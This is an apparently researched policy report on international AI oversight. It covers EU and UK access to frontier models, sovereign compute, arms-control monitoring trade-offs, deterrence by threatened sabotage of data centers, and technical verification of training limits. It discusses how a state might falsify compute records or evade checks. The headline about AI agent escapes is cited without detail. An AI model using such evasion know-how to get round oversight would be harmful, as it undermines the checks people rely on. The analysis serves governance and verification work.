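On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this was still the Commission's position on December 6.

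Any penalty is likely to take a while. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened cases within months of the rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The proceedings could also provoke President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### What Britain and the EU obtained

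UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The table compares its results with the EU's.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Negotiation, and legal powers since August 2026 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested by UK AISI | No access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested by UK AISI | ENISA, from September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access at launch | No access at launch |
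| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested by UK AISI before release | ENISA had access by September 10 |
| Developers' documents | Whatever they choose to share | Formal requests to more than 30 companies |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Fines, and ultimately loss of the market |

Britain has learned more about what the models can do. On December 1, UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that ordinary users face. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute's staff spent five months building a simulated company network for the tests, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours. A government with access only to the public version would have struggled to measure this, because the safeguards are there to stop such attacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh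 and Camilleri, 2026) adds that tests before release have let the institute identify dozens of vulnerabilities.

The EU has gathered a different kind of information, about training data and safety procedures, from companies that didn't want to cooperate. It is too early to conclude that legal power works worse than goodwill, because the AI Office had no enforcement powers when Anthropic turned the EU away in the spring.

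It is also unclear whether the new powers led to ENISA getting access to Mythos in September, about five weeks after the powers took effect. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said in May that the Commission would "ensure" access after August if needed. But Anthropic had made its offer that same month, ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and no published account suggests that the AI Office ordered an evaluation. The timing could fit either a company anticipating pressure or one finishing a slow negotiation after Washington relaxed its controls.

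Britain could pass a law giving UK AISI the power to compel access, but developers might then show the reluctance that RUSI describes. OpenAI's offer to the Commission shows that not every developer is reluctant. A cautious government might keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies, so that developers could talk to the testing body without giving evidence to the one that sets fines. The EU has come close to this by accident, with ENISA running models while the AI Office collects documents.

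### Do local data centers restore control?

Many governments want AI data centers on their own soil so that foreigners can't cut off their access. A data center is under the jurisdiction of the country where it stands, but its operator also answers to the country where it is headquartered. The United States and China both have laws that can require their companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world.

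Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often the two jurisdictions differ. They collected public information on 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total, and recorded who operated each one. They used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity, which few projects disclose.

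| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same as the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The Chinese row includes projects inside China, many of which are missing because China publishes little about them.

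These shares are uncertain because the operators of much of the investment are unidentified. If all of those operators were local, domestic companies would run 47% of the investment, and American companies would still run nearly half. If all of them were American, the American share would be 84%. The data are also old for such a fast-moving industry, since collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Some of the planned projects may never open.

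Washington doesn't automatically control computing abroad just because the operator is American. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim gives the government control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates. Microsoft, for instance, has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A legal claim may be enough for monitoring, though. The American government could require operators to keep records of foreign customers or check what those customers say about their computing. These requirements would work for chips that left the United States years ago.

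The host government also gains the power to send inspectors into the building, question the staff and demand electricity records, which it couldn't do at a site in Texas. But local hosting wouldn't have helped in June. The directive concerned models, and Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for all its customers, so a French hospital would have lost it even if the model had been running on machines in Paris.

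### What a sovereign AI program replaces

"Sovereign AI" usually means a program to reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI by paying for local data centers, models or both, though few such programs replace every layer of foreign technology.

| Layer | What a country can replace | What usually stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Site, building and power supply | Often the operator |
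| Chips | Their ownership | Design, manufacture and permission to export |
| Base model | A model trained at home | The starting model, if the country adapts an existing one |
| Local adaptation | Training on national languages and laws | Very little |
| Products | Software for agencies and companies | Sometimes the model inside |
| Testing | A national institute and its staff | Access to closed models |

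Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Singapore can adapt Qwen to local languages and keep using its copy, but Alibaba chose the original training data and decides whether to publish a successor. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems and Babcock plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". France already has Mistral, which trains its own models, though they lag well behind the leading American ones.

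All these projects still need chips, and even China, which makes its own, has struggled to replace Nvidia's. A country that buys from Nvidia remains exposed to American export rules, even if a local company owns the machines. Those rules would take longer to have an effect than the loss of a closed model, which Washington can cut off overnight, because chips already installed would keep working for years unless someone had built in a way to stop them.

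The German Marshall Fund considers full technological independence neither achievable nor practical for Europe. It expects governments to move national security work to European systems and leave most commercial users on American ones. In June, for example, France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, announced that it would replace data analysis software from the American company Palantir with a product from the French firm ChapsVision.

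A domestic model gives a government a fallback and people who know how to build AI, and the government can inspect its development as closely as it likes. But the government learns nothing from it about what OpenAI or DeepSeek is training. A state could spend billions on its own model and still need foreign help to learn what the strongest models can do.

### Options for smaller states

The cheapest option is to share the work of testing. Ten other countries have set up organizations similar to UK AISI, often with British help. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which several national institutes use. Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on common methods, according to Christoph. A small institute that couldn't spend five months building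 a simulated network could run one that another country had built.

Pooling also has drawbacks. A private test is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it, and developers could then train on it. Partners also can't test a model that none of them can obtain. When Washington stopped British access in September, any country relying on Britain's results would have lost its information about new American models as well. Even in normal times, a developer may let UK AISI test a model without letting it share the full results with others.

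A state can also bargain with access to its market, though few markets are large enough and developers may sell elsewhere instead. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. But the study period ended before the AI Office could impose fines.

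Those figures suggest that regulation has harmed Europe only modestly. The companies didn't delay or withhold any public release there in the first five months of 2026, and GovAI thinks American security controls may now be the greater obstacle. A country with five million people can't assume the same treatment, because a developer would lose little by leaving. It might do better to adopt rules close to the EU's, so that developers could reuse documents they wrote for the EU.

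Some smaller states have a stronger position as suppliers. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control system for advanced AI can work without such countries, so they could ask for access to models in return for taking part. A threat to withhold machines or memory would be harder to carry out, because doing so would hurt their own largest companies, invite American retaliation, and perhaps delay the chips they want to buy. The bargain is most believable when Washington needs something new from them, such as tighter limits on servicing machines in China.

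States without either kind of leverage can rely on open-weight models. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy or stop the state from testing it. The AI Security Institute puts the best of these models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, a delay that many public services could accept but a cyber defense agency might not. The state also has to pay for chips and engineers to run the model, and it has no supplier to call when something breaks. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the state would rely on Chinese companies continuing to publish them instead of on Washington's permission, and its testers couldn't rule out hidden behavior. It would still have to defend its networks against people using stronger closed models, and it would have to wait for Britain or the United States to publish their results to learn what those models can do.

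## Why do states resist being observed?

An outside government can learn much of what it wants to know about foreign AI only if the developer's home state lets observers in. States often refuse. Even a state that is keeping all its promises can have good reasons to do so, although refusing looks like an admission of cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states have agreed to so few limits on weapons.

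### The transparency-security trade-off

A state could end a rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying. When they check a military base for banned missiles, they also see how well the base is defended. Without that exposure, the state would have little reason to object, because an agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

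Coe and Vaynman therefore set two requirements for a deal. Monitoring must be transparent enough that cheating doesn't pay, and secure enough that the monitoring state wouldn't rather use what it learns to attack or race ahead. Call the state that might break the limit the builder and the state that watches it the monitor, and let τ be the chance that the monitor detects a year of secret work. A deal is possible only if some value of τ satisfies both requirements:

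τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

With some symbols renamed, the condition that sets the minimum is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

and the condition that sets the maximum is:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

In the invented example below, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future years together are worth 10, and conflict would destroy 1 of that 10.

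| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on next year's benefits relative to this year's | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a year of secret work succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of a year of secret work | 0.1 |
| N | What the builder gets once it has the new capability | 8 |
| C | What the builder gets without a deal | 4 |
| W | What the monitor gets by attacking or racing ahead | 5, plus whatever monitoring adds |
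| P | What the builder gets if the monitor catches and punishes it | 9 − W |
| S | What both sides together lose if the deal collapses | 1 |

The left side of the first condition is what the builder can expect to lose when its cheating comes to light, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating. The second condition adds up what each side could get by walking out. The monitor could exploit what it has learned, and the builder could shut the monitor out and build openly. If those two options are worth more than 10 together, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. With these numbers, W can't exceed 5.31:

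1 + 0.9W − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4) ≤ 10

If the monitor can detect nothing without the builder's cooperation, and the military value of what it learns is proportional to τ, then whether a deal is possible depends on how much perfect monitoring would add to W.

| Added to W by perfect monitoring | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
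| 0 | 61% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 68% | 78% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 72% | 52% | No |

In the last row, the builder would have to accept monitoring that catches at least 72% of violations, but anything above 52% would tempt the monitor to break the deal. So the two states can't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

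In their model, states can always make a deal if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. But the model assumes the builder can't achieve much before the monitor reacts, which may not be true of AI. If the chance of success in a year rose from 20% to 30% in this example, even perfect monitoring that revealed nothing else wouldn't deter cheating.

The trade-off is worse for activities that are small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse where a state keeps other secrets in the same place. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They didn't limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have kept track of which kind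 they were building. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

A very large AI data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its operator can switch the chips from civilian to military work much faster than a factory could switch to making bombers.

### What observers could learn from an AI program

An inspector who only wanted to know the size of a training run might come across several more valuable things.

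| What observers might learn | What a rival could do with it | Compared with nuclear inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Worse, because a copy works as well as the original |
| Training methods | Improve its own models | Worse, because an expert can remember a good idea |
| Customers' data | Read the records of companies and citizens | Worse, because a reactor holds no such records |
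| Military and intelligence uses | Learn what the state is planning or watching | Worse where secret and commercial work share machines |
| Location and weak points | Plan sabotage or an attack | Similar, though satellites already show the largest sites |

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors with access to the weights could therefore leave with a working copy of the model, whereas inspectors at a uranium plant may learn something about its design but can't take a working plant with them.

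Getting near a data center's computers is useful to a spy even without a password. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how a tenant or repair technician in a shared data center could plant a listening device or swap a component for one that sends information elsewhere. The paper is about ordinary commercial visitors. A state would watch foreign inspectors more closely, but it would also expect some of them to be trained spies.

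Leaks could also speed up the competition that an agreement was supposed to slow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that current approaches to mutual verification would require so much openness that technology could pass from one rival to the other. A leading state has more to lose from this than one that is behind, so the two are unlikely to want the same inspections.

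Military AI is the hardest to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares it with biological weapons, which states banned in 1972 under a treaty that has proved very difficult to verify. It expects military AI to be even harder, because software is intangible, changes quickly and is hard to distinguish from civilian products. Harack and colleagues think that after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on computing in data centers, but could still verify detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree.

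Some features of AI make observation less dangerous than it was for nuclear weapons. Private companies own most of the large American data centers, and commercial sites generally hold fewer state secrets than weapons factories. This advantage shrinks as armies and intelligence agencies move their work onto the same machines. Inspectors can't steal the weights of an open-weight model, because the developer has already published them. It may also be possible to check a computation without revealing its contents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that devices attached to AI chips could help resolve the trade-off between verification and secrecy in this way.

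### When monitoring gives a foreign state control

A state may also fear that whoever can inspect or license its chips will be able to disable them. China raised this fear about Nvidia's H20 in 2025. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes proposed hardware that would verify compliance and, optionally, enforce the rules automatically.

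Giving the monitor control can prevent a deal even if the monitor learns nothing. In the invented example, a deal is possible only if W, what the monitor could get from a conflict, is no more than 5.31. If a remote switch raised W by 0.35, to 5.35, before any inspector arrived, no level of monitoring would allow an agreement. The two states could design a switch that worked only if both consented, but then a state that broke the agreement could block its own punishment.

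### Laws that restrict what a state may show

Chinese and American laws already limit what companies and officials may tell foreigners. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security as well as formal state secrets. These terms are so broad that a data center manager in China would take a serious risk by answering a foreign official's questions without permission.

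In the United States, officials can't show classified work to a foreign inspector unless the government authorizes the disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so if American officials inspected OpenAI's data centers, they couldn't simply send their findings to Beijing. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes people who steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

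Governments that pass laws to carry out a treaty tend to keep exceptions. The United States wrote several into its laws and regulations when it opened civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA. Under the U.S. Code, inspections may not extend to financial data and certain other kinds of data unless the agreement with the IAEA requires it. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes activities of direct significance to national security. It also requires the government's permission before inspectors see information covered by arms export rules.

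The national security exception does little harm to nuclear inspections in the United States, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the country as a nuclear-armed state and inspectors aren't there to prove that it has no weapons. In an agreement to limit AI training, the same exception would hide military and intelligence computing, which a rival would probably care about most.

According to the State Department's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, countries such as Germany and Japan worried that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would put them at a commercial disadvantage, through the cost of inspections or the loss of industrial secrets. The United States offered to accept inspections itself to reassure these allies, and the offer was critical to winning them over. AI developers might likewise object less to inspectors who also visited their foreign competitors.

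### What Iraq taught nuclear inspectors

Annual IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared sites almost entirely missed the covert program that came to light in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. After the Gulf War, the inspectors had much more power but still needed to know where to look. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* recounts that national governments held what little extra information existed and passed it on with the sensitive details removed. One of the team's first goals was to use this information to trace a suspected centrifuge program for enriching uranium. Inspectors therefore still needed tips from intelligence agencies despite their stronger inspection rights, and an AI inspectorate would too.

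The Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that followed in 1997, covers much more than declared nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists information about every stage from uranium mines to nuclear waste, short-notice access to all buildings on a site, and access to places that make or import sensitive equipment. States must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. An AI equivalent would cover chip factories, undeclared rooms in declared data centers, and experiments too small to count as major training runs.

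Nuclear inspectors also work under many restrictions. The standard safeguards agreement, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces, includes these:

- Routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" and the site's records.
- A state may reject an inspector whom the agency proposes.
- The state's officials may accompany inspectors, as long as they don't delay them.
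- Inspectors may not operate a facility or give orders to its staff.
- The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' or a week's notice, though it may make some visits unannounced.

The agreement even limits inspectors' time. For a reactor, the maximum is one-sixth of a person-year, or about two months of one inspector's work each year. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can also ask for "managed access" to shield sensitive items during a visit. The IAEA must then arrange this and protect the state's confidential information, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

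These restrictions are less of a problem when inspectors are tracking a physical substance such as uranium, which has no equivalent in a data center. Inspectors can measure uranium at a few points, seal the container and check the seal on the next visit without learning much else about the plant.

### Why Iraq kept refusing

Iraq had stopped its weapons programs by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office. That office concealed the weapons programs, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

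Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was still hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Koblentz found no evidence for the now common explanation that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran, and plenty against it. A government that is refused access to a Chinese or American data center could make the same mistake, since the owner may be either hiding a forbidden training run or protecting an intelligence database on nearby machines.

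Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Iraq shows the weakness of this idea, because American intelligence infiltrated the inspectors there even though they worked for a UN commission. Both states would have to trust the inspectorate to report violations and to keep their rivals' spies out.

States can find it easier to agree on less intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept such visits itself. For the 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, it devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out the military bases where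 Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

Critics saw that omission as a flaw. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran would probably have rejected a deal without it, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. An AI agreement might similarly cover commercial data centers and leave out military ones. This would be useful only while the military sites were too small for a state to move the forbidden work there.

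### Nuclear tools and their AI equivalents

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI, and asked how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready. Three examples show how much depends on consent.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Whose consent it needs | Feasibility |
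|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, patents and chip shipments | Nobody's | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use and test results | The developer's | Medium |
| Compulsory list of nuclear material | List of all hardware in a data center | The state's, under a treaty | Low |

The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day, and software tags each one by country and facility. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. A research group could set up something similar for AI without asking any government's permission.

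A database of public sources is the most feasible tool but the least useful against a state that wants to hide something, because it can't contain what nobody has published. Lists of AI hardware would reveal more. Krawec suggests that developers submit them in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations. This would reduce the security risk but not remove it, because a complete list of one country's AI hardware would be an obvious target for a rival's hackers.

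### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If states won't let inspectors in, they might still restrain each other with threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), first with cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to deter both sides from racing ahead.

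The threat of sabotage works only if each side can see when the other is getting close to dangerous AI. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but there is no such signal for AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could build underground or spread the work over many sites. Even if the project were in plain view, a rival might not be able to judge how dangerous the AI was.

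In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold raises four related objections. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed when it surprised Washington in January 2025. A breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch at once. And the spying needed to follow a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

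Missing a real threat or mistaking a harmless project for one could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose 5 of 100 large foreign projects are real threats, and analysts correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They would flag 14 projects on average, and about two-thirds of those would be harmless.

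Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would cause panic and mistaken attacks in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think the leading projects are easy enough to find because the hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. They also think there would be time to react, citing projections that superintelligence would take months or years to arrive after their main warning sign, which is AI that does all the research needed to build its successor.

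Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with what each state can observe on its own and add inspections later. In their view, states won't accept verification without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would give them one.

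The reply about size is convincing for the largest data centers, but it doesn't solve the problem of recognizing the warning sign. Satellites can't show what a data center's chips are doing, so a rival would need spies or inspectors to tell whether the AI was designing its successor. A race would be dangerous without MAIM too, but a doctrine of attacking based on uncertain estimates could make each error more harmful.

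States may resist being observed because security weak enough to let a rival see an AI project could also let the rival steal the model. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, face this risk if they leave projects short of the highest level of security so that rivals can see them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to be able to follow American progress, partly because American companies are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. Delaney gives about a 25% chance that MAIM threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months, and thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification.

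Threats of sabotage give states another reason to resist observation, because details of a data center's power lines and cooling become more valuable to a rival planning to attack them. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would protect its data centers and deliberately make its progress hard to judge. If a state did this and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would see confirmation of its hostile intentions, but the state might instead be taking the threat of sabotage seriously.

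## Can a data center be checked without exposing its secrets?

Inspectors with access to a data center's files would learn whether its owner had kept a promise, but they might also copy the owner's best model. Researchers have therefore designed checks in which computers examine the work and people see only the result. No government is known to have used such a check on another country's data center, and some of the equipment exists only as a design.

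### A check from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China have each agreed not to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. China declares a data center with 10,000 H100s and says the center only runs existing models for customers. The United States wants to confirm this without seeing the models or the customers' data.

The owner keeps a record of everything the chips do, with each entry containing the program, its input data and its results. The record stays in the building, but the owner gives the United States a hash of every entry, a short string of characters that is calculated from the entry's contents and reveals practically nothing about them. If the owner later changed even one character of an entry, the hash would no longer match, so the owner can't alter the record undetected once it has handed over the hashes.

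Baker and colleagues propose comparing the record with a random sample of the data passing between servers, copied by devices called network taps. Chips training a large model constantly send each other updates to it, and this traffic would contradict an entry listing them as answering customers' questions.

Once the United States has the hashes, it picks entries at random. The owner loads them into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both governments have secured. The cluster recalculates each hash to confirm that the owner hasn't altered the entry, then reruns the work. The entry passes if the results are approximately the same. They may not match exactly because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

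For each entry, only a pass or fail result leaves the data center, which is one bit of information. Checking 216 entries would reveal at most 216 bits, or 27 bytes, even if a dishonest inspector had designed the tests to extract secrets. By comparison, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte.

The same cluster could test a model's abilities. A government that evaluates a foreign model today can't be sure that the developer uses the same version for its own work. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a sealed part of the chip, which runs only programs both sides have approved, to confirm that the code and weights under test are identical to those in use.

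Rerunning shows that the recorded work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would cover this gap with compute accounting, in which sensors measure how much work the chips did and inspectors check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. Neither method can find undeclared data centers, which other governments would have to look for with satellites, chip counts and informants.

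### How much work to rerun

If the owner falsifies *m* entries and the inspectors rerun a randomly chosen share *f* of all entries, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

| False entries | 0.1% rerun | 1% rerun | 10% rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

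Rerunning a small share of the work is therefore enough to catch a large violation but not a small one. Suppose each entry covers one hour of work by 100 chips. Over 90 days, the 10,000 chips would produce 216,000 entries. At 40% of peak speed, the work in one entry amounts to:

100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up about 6,900 entries, and the owner would have to falsify all of them to hide it. If inspectors reran 0.1% of the record, or 216 entries, they would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one falsified entry. If they reran only 0.01%, the chance would be 50%.

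The amount of work each entry covers matters as much as the share of entries rerun. If each entry covered a day of work by 1,000 chips, the same training run would take up only 29 entries. Rerunning 0.1% of the record would catch the run 3% of the time, and inspectors would have to rerun about 10% for a 95% chance of catching it. An agreement should therefore require entries that each cover a small amount of work.

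The computing cost is low. Rerunning 0.1% of the work of 10,000 chips would take about 10 similar chips. These would cost $300,000 at the price Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 per H100. The secure building, its guards and the storage for the record would probably cost more than the chips.

The check could also be fast enough to interrupt a violation. If inspectors reran 0.1% of the entries as the owner produced them, they would have an even chance of picking a false one by the time the forbidden run was a tenth complete. They would still need to finish the rerun, which would take 10 chips at least 10 hours for an entry that originally took 100 chips one hour.

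These figures assume that a false entry always fails when rerun. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might be able to fake results it never computed, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. If a false entry failed only 10% of the time, the 99.9% chance of detection in the example would drop to 50%. Rerunning ten times as much work would restore it, but only if entries failed independently of one another. If a faking method worked on every entry, the check would miss it no matter how much work the inspectors reran.

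### Who would trust the trusted cluster?

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The data center's owner would worry that the computers were spying devices, and the other government would worry that the owner had rigged them to always report compliance.

Baker and colleagues would divide control of the cluster. The inspecting government would supply, guard and operate the computers. The owner would control the space around them, where it could limit how much data leaves, supervise the operators and stop them from taking storage devices out. A large metal enclosure might be necessary to block radio signals. If the owner knew which tests the inspectors planned to run, it could also check that the output contained only the results of those tests.

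The taps and sensors need similar precautions because they would sit inside the owner's data center. As with a separate location-checking device, both sides could agree on a public design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

China's move to its own chips adds a problem. If the data center used Huawei's Ascends, the United States would have to either reproduce their results on American chips, where the results might match less closely, or allow Huawei's chips into the cluster and find some way to trust them.

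The data center's chips could sign a record of every program they run, so inspectors wouldn't have to infer anything from outside. But those records would depend on the chips' security, and chip security has a poor history. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in comparable features of its own and AMD's products. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-center processors as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

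### Six layers and a shared data center

To avoid depending on any one of these methods, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it relies on | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' own work | Better security designs, and manufacturers willing to adopt them |
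| 2. Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Taps, software to analyze the samples, trusted clusters |
| 3. Physical sensors | Power draw and similar signals, combined with rerunning | Sensors, tamper-proof server cases, trusted clusters, reliable estimates of the power each job should use |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Safe ways to report, and protection for those who do |
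| 5. Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Agreed access to staff |
| 6. Intelligence agencies | Spying and intercepted messages | Little that is new |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, but the layers that depend on people could start sooner. They describe the six layers as largely independent, but the second and third would probably both use trusted clusters, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both.

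A paper by Harack and colleagues, whose first two authors are at the University of Oxford, proposes putting simple hardware built only for verification in every monitored data center. Governments would also jointly build and inspect one "mutually verified data center" to do the hardest part, which is analyzing sensitive information without revealing it. They would then have only one complex site to secure together, but its failure would affect every check that depended on it.

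Harack and colleagues assume that the scheme must work in a world where developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the compute a given ability requires, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover. They still expect states to be able to verify rules on data centers after five years of serious effort. They are less sure about verifying a system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies, which they rate as impossible today and a "maybe" after five years.

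Scher and Thiergart gave a shorter estimate for one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. In November 2024 they wrote that engineers could probably design and test this processor in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips.

Two years later, the technology is at the pilot stage. The British hardware company Amodo is building a system that reruns work from a single rack of H200s fitted with network taps, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's confidence that the technology will work is weaker evidence than Lucid's tests should eventually provide, because Amodo develops verification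 equipment.

### Using inspectors instead of instruments

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could send inspectors to count a data center's chips, look for tampering and install cameras to show whether anyone removed any chips. These inspections would serve the same purpose as a location check built into every chip. MIRI thinks they could start almost immediately, whereas current chips aren't secure enough to stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting a chip's secret key and faking its location. The observed state would give up some secrecy, because the inspectors would see the inside of the building.

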